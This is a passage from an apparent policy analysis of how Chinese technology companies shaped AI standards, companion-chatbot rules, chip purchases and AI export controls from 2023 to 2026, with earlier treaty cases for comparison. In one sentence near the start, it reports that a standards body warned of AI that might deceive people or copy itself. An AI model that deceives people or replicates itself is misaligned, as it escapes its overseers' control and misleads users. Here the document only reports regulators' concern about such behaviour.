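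TC260 made other parts stricter. Companies already could not train on information that the cybersecurity laws required them to block, and the February document extended this ban to information blocked under policy documents. Geopolitechs calls this a more ambiguous category in *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. Companies also had to suspend users who entered illegal material three times in a row or five times in a day, and to assess whether their chip supply was secure. In a new paragraph, TC260 advised them to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological weapons. The main text of the 2025 standard omits the chip assessment and this paragraph, and lets companies set their own limits for suspending users.

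The clearest sign of company influence is the end of a ban on unregistered foundation models. The October draft prohibited companies from using such models even for research and development. In February TC260 narrowed the ban to public services built on another company's model. This still ruled out American company Meta's free model, Llama, which many smaller Chinese developers had adapted. The draft national standard of May 2024 dropped the ban. Geopolitechs attributes the change to "substantial questioning" by the AI industry and many experts, after which regulators recognised the problem.

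The critics made a precise request, and the result they wanted followed within three months. However, Geopolitechs does not name the companies that complained, and they may not have been the ones on the drafting list. Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu had their own registered models and could have gained customers from the ban. Removing the ban mainly helped companies that built products on other people's models. The state also had a reason to drop the ban, because it wanted more businesses to use AI.

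For the rest of the standard, the drafting lists show that companies had access to the drafting but not how they used it. TC260 does not publish who proposed what, so outsiders cannot tell whether, for example, a Baidu engineer argued for a pass rate of 90 percent instead of 95. In a study for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Junhua Zhu describes Chinese AI standard-setting as "enterprise-led and state-guided", with the state starting, supporting and later supervising the process. The generative AI standard fits that description on technical matters, but its list of political risks largely repeats the bans in the Interim Measures, and companies had little room to change it.

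The state may also make some future standards mandatory. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reports in *TC260 Standards Week 2026* that TC260's working group on AI security discussed two projects for mandatory standards that year. The group's members include several companies with foreign investment.

### The games draft and the fall in share prices

Financial markets had a much more visible effect on a draft about online games. On 22 December 2023 the National Press and Publication Administration, which regulates games, proposed rules to limit players' spending. Companies would no longer be allowed to reward players for logging in every day, spending money for the first time or spending several times in a row. They would also have to cap how much each player could put into an account.

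Tencent's shares fell by about 12 percent that day and NetEase's by about 25 percent, erasing nearly $80 billion of their combined market value. Both companies earned a lot of money from games, and investors remembered how the crackdown had begun. A Tencent executive responded that the company would not have to change its business model fundamentally. The statement was meant to calm investors and was not a public attack on the draft.

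The regulator began to back down the next day, when it promised to study the complaints and revise the text. On 25 December it approved 105 new Chinese games, an unusually large batch. In early January 2024 Reuters reported that the authorities had removed Feng Shixin, head of the publishing bureau in the party's propaganda department, which oversees the regulator. Reuters' sources linked his removal to the draft. The regulator took the draft off its website without explanation on 23 January, the day after the comment period ended.

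This is hard to explain without the fall in share prices. The regulator had planned a month of consultation but changed its tone within a day, before most companies could have prepared a detailed submission. Officials also rarely lose their jobs because a draft attracts critical comments. Tencent and NetEase may have complained in private, but the leadership could see the fall in their shares without being told.

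The draft was especially embarrassing because earlier that December the party's annual economic meeting had ordered officials to check that non-economic policies were consistent with economic ones. The March 2022 order to consult financial regulators about market-moving policies had been a similar warning. Chinese shares kept falling after the draft's release. On 22 January Premier Li Qiang chaired a meeting that called for stronger measures to stabilise them, and the draft disappeared the next day.

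The same regulator had shown no such concern in August 2021, when it restricted children's playing time. Game companies' shares had fallen that summer too, but the leadership wanted the limits and kept them. Market pressure worked in 2024 because the leadership was worried about the economy and was not strongly committed to the draft.

This is structural weight rather than influence, since the companies did not have to do anything. It gives more protection to Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, whose share prices can fall publicly, than to ByteDance and DeepSeek, which were private. A technical rule on model testing is much less likely to frighten investors than a limit on what customers may spend.

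### The AI law that did not arrive

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it was preparing to submit a draft AI law to the legislature, and it repeated this in 2024. Its 2025 legislative plan, published in May, dropped the law and mentioned only general work on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The government had never published a draft. Jia and Long (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, noted in January 2026 that China still had no dedicated AI statute, so regulators had to base their AI rules on laws about other subjects.

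The State Council did not publish a reason for the change. The technology was changing quickly, and a law is harder to revise than a ministry's rule or a standard. The government also worried about slowing an industry that was catching up with the United States. Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, says the government had become "much more cautious" since the first wave of AI rules and that the CAC preferred to work through TC260. In October 2025 the legislature did add an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but it dealt only generally with supporting research and managing risks.

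No large technology company is known to have publicly asked the government to drop the law, though some may have lobbied against it in private. In March 2025 Lei Jun, the founder of Xiaomi and a member of the legislature, asked for faster legislation on the misuse of AI to imitate faces and voices. His proposal was narrower than the planned law, but it suggests that company founders did not oppose all AI legislation.

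It is also unclear whether the companies were better off without an AI law. Scholars had written model laws to show what the government might adopt. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed requiring permits for AI products on a "negative list", which would have meant more work for companies. Another group, led by the law professor Zhang Linghan, proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted works under some conditions, a concession companies had failed to get in July 2023.

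Companies probably benefited mainly because fines stayed low. A ministry rule that isn't backed by a law or a State Council regulation can normally set fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if a violation has harmed people's life and health or financial security. A national law could have set fines as a share of sales, as the antitrust law does. Companies therefore had good reason to welcome the law's removal from the plan, but there is no evidence that they caused it.

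### Chatbots as friends and partners

The CAC returned to binding rules on 27 December 2025, when it published a draft on "human-like" AI, aimed mainly at chatbots that act as friends, relatives or romantic partners. Chinese policy experts had been discussing the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the American service Character.ai. That September, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 had listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk. Alibaba and Huawei helped with the framework, according to its acknowledgments (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Companies were therefore present when experts were identifying the problem, though nothing shows that Alibaba or Huawei raised it.

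The CAC accepted comments on the draft until 25 January 2026. It issued the final rules on 10 April with the NDRC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator, and they took effect on 15 July. The news site Huanqiu carried the Chinese text of the draft, and the law firm City-Yuwa published a Japanese translation of the final rules. These are the most important differences:

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final rules of April 2026 |
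|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with people (Article 2) | Only "continuous" emotional interaction, with customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research excluded if they do not involve it (Article 2) |
| Training on users' conversations | Each user must separately consent (Article 15) | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information (Article 16) |
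| A user who threatens suicide | A human must take over the conversation, and the provider must contact a guardian or emergency contact (Article 11) | The provider must offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact (Article 13) |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives or other people close to them (Article 13) | Safety warnings and guidance (Article 15) |
| Children | Emotional companions allowed if a guardian agrees (Article 12) | No virtual relatives or partners for anyone under 18, and parental consent for other human-like services for children under 14 (Article 14) |
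| Official inspections | Provincial officials must inspect and audit a provider on site if they think it necessary (Article 26) | Provincial officials may inspect on site if they think it necessary (Article 27) |
| Fines | None of its own (Article 29) | Up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if the violation has harmed someone's life or health (Article 30) |

Companies probably gained the most from the change to training data. Almost all of them use conversations to improve their models, and TC260's standard lets them do so unless a user opts out. The draft would have required users to opt in, and most people never change default settings. Under the final rules, companies can train on ordinary conversations without separate consent, although people often tell a companion about their health or other sensitive matters.

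Singer and Sheehan (2026) had predicted this change in February in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. They called the consent rule "a prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely" because it would hurt China's competitiveness in AI, as CAC officials presumably knew. They also doubted that the CAC would apply such strict rules to every chatbot. Their prediction shows that an informed observer could see where the draft conflicted with the state's economic goals. It doesn't show whether the CAC acted because companies complained, since economic officials had the same reason to object as companies did.

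The new exclusions protect products that the large companies sell to businesses, such as customer service bots and office assistants. Jia and Long had pointed out in early January, while the CAC was still accepting comments, that the meaning of "emotional interaction" was unclear. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helped write TC260's generative AI document, proposed a more technical test. The rules would apply if a conversation met two of three conditions: the AI recognised the user's emotions, its answers depended on the emotions it recognised, and it spoke in a consistently empathetic style. The agencies instead added the word "continuous" and a list of excluded services. The exclusions do not fully protect a general chatbot, because a user who first asks it for help with a spreadsheet may later confide in it every night.

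Critics outside the companies also had good arguments against human takeover. Jeremy Daum, an American scholar of Chinese law, warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user had thought private could make a crisis worse. Providers would also have needed enough trained staff to answer at any hour. In *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown warned clients that human takeover and other duties might require "fundamental changes" to products.

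No submission from ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent or MiniMax, which runs the companion app Xingye, has been published. *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* (Geopolitechs) reports "heated discussion" of the draft in China's AI community, so companies probably did comment. But the wording of the changes can't be traced to any particular company.

Markets do not explain the changes either. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, during the consultation, and its shares rose sharply on the first day.

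The state itself wanted more companion apps. Dong and Wang (2026), legal scholars writing in a university journal, point out that the State Council's 2025 policy on spreading AI through the economy called for faster development of "companion-type" applications. The final rules encourage providers to offer services for children and older people, add state support for algorithms and chips, and drop a phrase about preventing "abuse and loss of control". As in 2023, the CAC had published a strict draft alone and then issued a milder text with the NDRC and MIIT. MLex's *China sets rules for companionship AI, balances oversight with innovation* (2026) describes the final rules as "prudent and inclusive", but the draft had already promised that kind of supervision.

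Companies lost on the protection of children. The final text bans virtual partners for teenagers, even with parental consent, and requires providers to find ways to identify underage users. It also prohibits flattering users so much that they become emotionally dependent. The new fines are the highest that a ministry can normally set, though Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts them at only about $1,500 to $30,000. An order to shut down a service would cost a large company far more.

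Several companies then removed products instead of adapting them. Tencent removed a custom character feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance told Doubao users on 3 July that the chatbot's custom agents would go offline on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. On 4 July, Alibaba announced that Qwen would disable human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July. Users had been able to turn either chatbot into a named tutor, assistant or companion with its own personality, and many protested against losing their chat histories.

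Doubao gave "product function adjustments" as its reason and did not mention the rules. But both apps far exceeded the 100,000 monthly users at which a human-like service needs a safety assessment, and checking every user-created character would have been difficult. A company can therefore win changes to a draft and still drop a product because the final rule makes it too troublesome to keep. The withdrawals also suggest that custom companions mattered less to Alibaba and ByteDance than their general chatbots, which stayed online. The concession on training data also covered those chatbots if regulators treated them as human-like services.

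### Company pledges

Companies have also made promises that no rule required. In December 2024 seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments through the AIIA. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers try to make their models misbehave before release, protect their data and computer systems, and be more open about what their models could do. Some of this was already expected of them, because TC260 had told providers in its February document to test their models and inform users of their limits.

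The next large pledge was about AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks and use other software. On 4 November 2026, twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a "Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development" at an internet conference in Wuzhen. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that MIIT's think tank CAICT led the group. The founders promised to work on eight areas, including security, user protection, compatibility between companies' agents and wider use of agents in manufacturing. They also agreed to accept oversight by industry associations and the public.

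Critics in the United States and Europe often suspect that companies there make such promises to avoid binding rules. That strategy would be risky in China, where the AIIA's earlier pledge on recommendation algorithms did not prevent a binding rule on the same subject.

The government set its policy on agents six months before the convention, when the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued joint opinions in May 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The opinions' title covers both "standardized application" and "innovative development", and the convention likewise combines safety promises with plans to spread the technology. Companies would also be unlikely to make some of these promises unprompted. Tencent and Alibaba earn money by keeping people inside their own apps, so they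 have little commercial reason to make it easy for a rival's agent to work there.

The state also writes self-regulation into its binding rules. The December 2025 draft on human-like AI encouraged industry bodies to strengthen self-discipline, and the final version directs them to do so and to guide providers on how to comply. A pledge organised by CAICT is therefore more like an early, voluntary stage of state policy than an alternative to it. Companies still have reasons to take part, because they can argue over the wording before it becomes a requirement and learn what MIIT is likely to ask for next.

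## 2025 and 2026: chips, Manus and the export of AI models

The rules on chatbots and AI companions mainly concern what people in China see, and companies often wanted the same changes to them as the economic ministries did. Company and state interests are easier to tell apart in national security decisions. In 2025 and 2026, officials had to decide whether companies could buy American chips, whether a start-up could sell itself to an American company, and which AI technology developers could send abroad. In each case, at least some companies had a commercial reason to want something officials were inclined to refuse.

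### Nvidia's chips

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent need large numbers of chips to train and run their models, and the American company Nvidia makes better ones than any Chinese supplier. The state has a reason to let the companies buy from Nvidia, because it wants strong Chinese models. But it also wants the companies to buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, so that the United States cannot cut off their supply. Huawei stands to gain from every order that Nvidia loses, so the large technology companies had no common position to put to the government.

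In July 2025 the US government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier American limits. On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained "backdoors" that would let outsiders locate it or shut it down. Bloomberg reported in August that officials were urging Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Some companies had planned to order tens of thousands of them.

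The companies did better with the H200, a much more powerful chip that President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to China. That month, Reuters reported that ByteDance and Alibaba had asked Nvidia about buying it and were waiting to hear what Beijing would allow. In late January 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, subject to conditions that officials were still writing.

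But approval did not lead quickly to deliveries. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Reuters report from mid-May that the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including the same three, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Nvidia had not delivered any when Fudan published its analysis on 25 May. On 15 May, Trump had said that China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and because it wanted to develop its own chips. That is hard to reconcile with the approval reported in January, unless Beijing's conditions were so strict that the companies could not use it.

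The American terms also gave Beijing reasons to hesitate. Nvidia had to pay the US government a share of its revenue from the sales, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which increased Chinese fears of tampering. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, exporters also had to certify that the chips would not go to military or intelligence users and that Chinese buyers would screen their own customers. The United States would also normally refuse exports to Chinese-owned data centres in other countries. The Fudan analysis argues that accepting such terms could amount to recognising Washington's authority over the rules of the supply chain. It adds that Chinese chips made up more than 41 percent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025, so Beijing could wait.

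If the news reports are right, Beijing made an exception for companies that had shown interest in the H200 a few weeks earlier. This is weak evidence of influence, because their known enquiries went to Nvidia and nobody has published a request from any of them to the Chinese government. Officials who wanted Chinese models to catch up also had their own reason to treat the H200 differently from the H20, because the H200 would help much more. Fudan's list of things that China has to balance includes the companies' "legitimate procurement needs", alongside secure supplies and a domestic chip industry. But three of the country's most important AI developers had not received a chip almost four months after the reported approval, and neither government had put their needs first.

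### Manus and the start-ups that moved abroad

In the Manus case, the state blocked a company's plans outright. Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up, drew attention in the spring of 2025 for its AI agent. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Within two weeks several Chinese ministries had begun an investigation, according to the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang* (2026). In April 2026 the NDRC office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was independent again.

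China investigated whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In early June the authorities issued broad new rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology, data or national security. These appear to be the State Council's regulation on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July. A research institute at Fudan University had criticised what it called "bathing-style" expansion abroad, in which a company develops its technology in China, washes off its origins with a Singapore holding company and sells itself to an American buyer.

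The founders had agreed to the sale, and the state overruled them even though this might discourage other founders and investors, on whom it depends for new companies. However, Manus is a poor guide to how much Alibaba or Tencent can achieve by lobbying. It was a small company that tried to leave China's jurisdiction, and there is no sign that it asked officials for permission first. A company with hundreds of millions of Chinese users cannot leave in the same way, so it has more reason to negotiate.

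There is no evidence that any large Chinese company asked for the order against Meta. Several were building their own agents and may have been glad that the order kept a Chinese competitor's technology from Meta, but the state's security concerns are enough to explain the decision.

### The closed meetings of June and July 2026

By the summer, officials were considering controls that would directly affect the largest companies. Chinese AI models had become popular abroad after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, partly because they were cheap. Many were also open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and adapt them. In July, Reuters reported a month of meetings about whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including some not yet released. MOFCOM led the meetings, and NDRC officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended.

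Three people familiar with the discussions described them to Reuters. Two said the possible limits covered both closed and more open models. One said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. The scope was still undecided, and two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

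The Financial Times gave a somewhat different account later in July. As quoted in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, two people involved said that MOFCOM had discussed limiting foreign downloads of model weights and transfers of key training data abroad, while still letting overseas customers use the models and services. Because the accounts differ, it is unclear whether the later exemption for online access was a concession after companies objected, or whether officials never seriously intended to restrict it.

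Events in the United States help explain the timing of the talks. In June the US government ordered that foreign nationals be denied access to Fable and Mythos, the most advanced models from the American company Anthropic. It later lifted the controls on Fable but allowed only certain trusted American organisations to use Mythos, which is designed for cybersecurity work. Two of the Reuters sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China by exploiting software flaws. If the United States was treating its best models as a national asset, Chinese officials had reason to consider doing the same.

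Chinese legal experts had already discussed such a system in May, at a round table summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. They proposed that developers of basic open-source tools should only have to file them with the authorities, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The state would bar the most sensitive models from public release or restrict them to use within China.

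None of the three companies answered Reuters' questions, and no submission from any of them has been published. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, spoke publicly about a different matter, saying that China needed its own version of Mythos. That position suited 360's business of selling security products to the government. The other companies' preferences have to be inferred from their businesses. Alibaba sells access to its models through its cloud service, and Z.ai had won users abroad with GLM-5.2, a model that came close to American ones at a fraction of the cost. Both would have lost customers if foreigners could no longer use Chinese models.

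### What MOFCOM proposed in October

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48 (2026), which proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26.

The prohibited AI technologies include systems that generate and alter malicious software, and models that provide services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in its data law. High-performance agents for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure are also on the list. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would need a licence. So would the core technology of any model that meets one of three tests:

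- Its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

These limits cover some of the best-known Chinese models. *Nanfengchuang* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Separate limits for agents cover planning technology that can break a job into at least 20 steps with a specified accuracy, and systems in which at least 60 agents work together.

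The exemptions remove much of the controls' practical effect. MOFCOM said in its published answers to journalists (2026) that the controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, receives the model's answers but not its weights. MOFCOM therefore does not count such use as exporting the model. It also excludes subscription software and small versions of models that run on a user's own device.

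| Subject | What officials discussed in June and July | What MOFCOM proposed in October |
|---|---|---|
| Online use by foreigners | Restricting access, according to Reuters; keeping access, according to the Financial Times | No control on APIs, websites, apps or subscription software |
| Weights that foreigners can download | Limits on downloads | No control on weights already public; automatic licences for new open-source releases |
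| Training data | Limits on sending key data abroad | A ban or licence requirement for models trained on sensitive data |
| Foreign ownership | Limits on who may fund start-ups | Companies must register transfers of listed technology, including when a foreign party takes control of its owner |
| Leaks and theft | An offence under the national security law | Nothing in the announcement |

The last two subjects may reappear in other rules. An export catalogue isn't where officials would create a new crime or decide who may invest in a start-up, so the absence of these subjects from the catalogue does not mean that companies persuaded officials to drop them.

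Some controls took effect at once. From 16 October companies had to register with MOFCOM before selling or licensing the listed technologies abroad, even if they had already begun the transaction. They had to state the recipient, country, intended use and expected price. The requirement to register a change of control covers transactions much like the Manus sale. *Nanfengchuang* describes that case as an important cause of the new export policy.

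### Which companies gain from the exemptions

The exemption for online access suits companies that keep their weights private, as Baidu does with ERNIE 5.0, and those that rent out models through the cloud. The exemption for published technology is more valuable to open-weight developers. DeepSeek had already released V4-Pro's full weights under a permissive licence, so the new controls would have little effect on that model. For future releases, developers would need a licence, which MOFCOM says it would issue almost as soon as they applied.

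The proposals are stricter for a company that wants to install a restricted, unpublished model on a foreign customer's own servers. A bank or government might ask for this to keep its data at home. MOFCOM would treat the installation as a technology export and require a licence, but would apply the easier procedure if the developer used its own cloud abroad. That procedure also covers computing centres that Chinese companies build and run overseas. This probably favours Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, over young developers that rent their computing power. Alibaba attended the June and July meetings, but there is no evidence that it asked for the distinction.

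Easier licensing also covers having chips made abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards. The chip provision would help companies that design AI chips but need foreign factories to produce them.

### How much the companies changed

The evidence that companies were consulted is unusually good for a Chinese AI rule. MOFCOM said that it and the science ministry had "fully" listened to the main companies before publishing the proposals, and had also asked research institutes and industry bodies to assess them. The press had independently reported in July that the meetings were taking place, so the evidence does not come only from a ministry with an incentive to present its consultation as thorough.

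The best evidence that these talks changed the text comes from Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in them. They spoke to Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, for an article published six days after the announcement. They compared the proposals with a first draft from some months earlier and said officials had kept adjusting some of the AI controls to follow developments in the industry. They also said the published policy reflected many concerns and suggestions that companies had raised in the meetings.

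This evidence is more direct than any for the generative AI rules of 2023, where no one involved in the drafting has described the companies' part. But the lawyers did not name a company, a request or a clause, and the first draft is not public. Yuyuan Tantian also wrote the article to answer fears that China was cutting off AI exports, so it had a reason to emphasise cooperation. Some of the adjustments may have been purely technical. A threshold of two trillion parameters would need updating as models grew, and company engineers could supply the figures without asking for a lighter rule. The companies would still have influenced the rule through their expertise if officials would otherwise have chosen a different number.

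The exemption for online access is weak evidence of successful lobbying. The Financial Times' sources described it as part of the plan in July, three months before the public consultation, though the companies could have argued for it in the earlier meetings. The exemption also fits the controls' purpose of withholding the technology from foreigners, because a company that sells them access through an API keeps the model's weights on its own machines.

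The treatment of open-source releases is harder to explain by security alone. Once a developer publishes its weights, no ministry can recall them, and foreign rivals can study them as easily as friendly governments can. In July officials had discussed limiting downloads, but by October they were offering automatic licences. Companies such as Z.ai had a strong interest in this change and had met the officials before it happened. If lobbying affected the proposals, it most likely affected this part.

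The state also had its own reasons to protect open-source releases. MOFCOM named support for open source as one of its main considerations in drafting the AI controls. It also promised to support AI in developing countries and to give extra help with technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Developers abroad who build products on Chinese models give China commercial and diplomatic influence that it would lose if those models disappeared. Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is showing it can shut off the outflow of AI but is not doing so now. An automatic licence fits this reading because it lets companies keep publishing while the state creates a procedure that it could tighten later.

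Other ministries may have defended open-source releases too. The NDRC, which promotes the wider use of AI, attended the summer meetings, and its officials could have raised the same objections as the companies. Without the first draft, there is no way to tell whether the licence terms came from a company, a ministry or MOFCOM's original plan.

### What happened after the announcement

DeepSeek and MiniMax, the first companies to use the registration system, had no visible difficulty. By 22 October, both had registered, released models as open source and licensed technology for use abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian. Their cases show that officials were willing to let transactions through in the first week, when foreign reaction was most anxious, but officials might treat a more sensitive model or a buyer they distrusted differently.

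The public could comment until 15 November on the technologies, the thresholds and the exemptions. Comments from organisations had to carry an official seal, so a company could not object anonymously. The announcement did not promise to publish the responses, and no large company is known to have released its own. The Dacheng lawyers said that companies now most wanted clearer guidance on how to apply the rules, a modest request that is safe to make in public. MOFCOM had apparently not issued a final catalogue by early December.

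### Whether companies count for less when security is at stake

Some evidence suggests that companies lose influence as a subject becomes more important to national security. When the state drafted the Cybersecurity Law quickly, outsiders had only a formal chance to comment. Security concerns also led officials to stop companies from ordering Nvidia chips they wanted, and led the NDRC to undo a sale that Manus and Meta had agreed.

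Officials treated the export of advanced models as a security matter but still spent weeks discussing the proposals with the companies that make the models. They needed to know what a model's weights reveal, how foreign customers use it and which thresholds would cover the right systems. A more technical security rule can therefore increase the state's need for company expertise. The companies seem to have had little say over whether there would be controls, but more chance to influence which transactions would need a licence.

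Companies did not have an equal chance to give their views. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai met officials months before publication, while a small developer absent from those meetings could comment only after compulsory registration had begun. Security decisions may make a few large companies more important as advisers even if they reduce the influence of the industry as a whole. They also leave less public evidence, because officials and companies settle more of the argument in private. Outsiders will therefore miss some of the companies' influence and may conclude too readily that there was none.

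The companies' best results came where the state also wanted to sell or spread Chinese AI abroad, so the proposals are not evidence of what would happen if company and state aims conflicted. The final catalogue could provide a better test if MOFCOM extended automatic licences to unpublished models on foreign customers' own servers, because companies would gain sales while the state gave up some control over the technology. If companies had publicly requested that change before the decision, it would be stronger evidence of their influence than any of the exemptions proposed in October.

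## 1993 to 2022: company interests in earlier international agreements

China wrote its AI rules and export controls alone, so companies had only their own government to persuade. In treaty talks, foreign governments also make demands, and the state may have to trade a company's interests for something else it wants. China has not yet joined an AI inspection treaty, but it has accepted international inspections of its chemical plants and bargained over a tariff treaty for technology products. After refusing for more than a decade, it also let American regulators examine the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York.

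### Inspectors at chemical plants

China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in January 1993, and the treaty took effect in 1997. Members declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of them. In a 2023 paper for the OPCW, China said it had the most declared and inspected facilities of any member. It had submitted 12 national declarations and received 75 industrial inspections since 2018.

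China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 260 inspections from the start of the treaty to June 2011, and later put the total at 710 by March 2025. Of the 467 inspections up to the end of 2016, 107 concerned chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China in 1945, not factories. Inspectors came 39 times in 2016, and 28 of those visits were to plants that handle controlled chemicals. Nine of the 28 were in the coastal province of Jiangsu. At one plant the inspectors took samples and analysed them on site.

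The National Office for the Implementation of Chemical Weapons Convention, within MIIT, runs the system and prepares companies for visits. Ministries coordinate through a joint meeting, which China Daily mentions in an official text on arms control. The office's yearly report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)* (2025), describes a practice inspection on 29 August 2016 at a petrochemical plant in Urumqi owned by CNPC, a state-owned oil company. The exercise tested how well the region could receive international inspectors and was also meant to guard against "safety risks". The head of the party's discipline inspection group at MIIT supervised it in person. MIIT, which also promotes China's AI industry, therefore already has long experience preparing industrial sites for foreign inspectors.

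No known record shows that a Chinese chemical company affected China's position in the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations, which ended in 1992. The documents that governments submitted early that year suggest China had other priorities. According to a record of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, Australia submitted a report on a trial inspection of a chemical plant and a survey of its chemical industry, while China submitted information about chemical weapons that a foreign state had abandoned on its territory. These are only a few documents from a long negotiation, and China has not published its internal discussions. Its chemical companies may not have needed to lobby, because the state owned most of the large ones and their ministries could speak for them. The treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay outside it, which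 gave China an economic reason to join whether or not companies lobbied for it.

The American chemical industry's part in the talks is much better documented. The Chemical Manufacturers Association represented 193 companies with more than 90 percent of the country's capacity for basic chemicals, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) page *Industry strongly supports CWC*. Before the United States ratified the treaty, the association's president, Fred Webber, told the Senate that his members had begun with many concerns, especially about trade secrets. "We helped develop the protocols guiding the treaty's inspection and record-keeping requirements," he said in testimony quoted in FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*. He added that the industry had repeatedly tested those protocols. Webber was trying to persuade senators that the treaty was safe for business, so he had reason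 to emphasise the industry's role. Even so, he publicly described a specific contribution to the inspection terms, and no Chinese company is known to have done the same.

### The tariff talks of 2013

In the 1996 Information Technology Agreement, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed to abolish tariffs on computers, telephones, chips and similar goods. They later began negotiating to add newer products, and by July 2013 they had 256 candidates. ITIF (2013), an American technology policy think tank, reported that China listed 148 of them as sensitive and wanted to exclude 106 altogether. The European Union listed ten as sensitive, the United States one and Canada none. Negotiators suspended the talks that month, and in a statement of 17 July the USTR (2013), the American trade representative, blamed China's position.

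AJOT's *US, EU say China's exemption demands jeopardize WTO technology deal* reported that China had 130 sensitive products on its list and did not publicly explain it at the time. When the talks broke down again in November, Commerce Minister Gao Hucheng said it was normal for countries at different stages of development to make different claims, according to Li (2013), *US suspension of ITA talks is disappointing, minister says*. By then China had reduced its exclusions to 59. It had moved other products to a list for slow tariff phase-outs, often over as long as a decade, according to Cargo Business News (2013).

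The government appears to have drawn up the list to protect producers that compete with imports. It included next-generation semiconductors and medical imaging equipment, where foreign companies led and tariffs gave Chinese producers some protection. But China was also the world's largest exporter of information technology, and its exporters stood to gain from lower tariffs abroad. Companies that assembled electronics from imported parts would also have benefited from lower tariffs at home. Even if officials had only wanted to follow companies' wishes, they would have had to choose between these groups.

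No published request from a Chinese company matches an item on the list. Kennedy had found through interviews that Chinese electronics firms were lobbying on economic policy years earlier, so some producers quite likely asked for protection. But the ministries responsible for industrial policy also wanted China to make its own advanced chips, and they could have chosen many of the same products without any company's help. The documented lobbying came from abroad. In July 2013 foreign industry associations wrote directly to Vice Premier Wang Yang, complaining in TIA's *Global Industry Letter to PRC Vice Premier Wang Yang on ITA Expansion* (2013) that China's list was more than twice as long as any other country's. Another letter came from 34 semiconductor executives in October, and 41 technology associations from around the world sent one in December.

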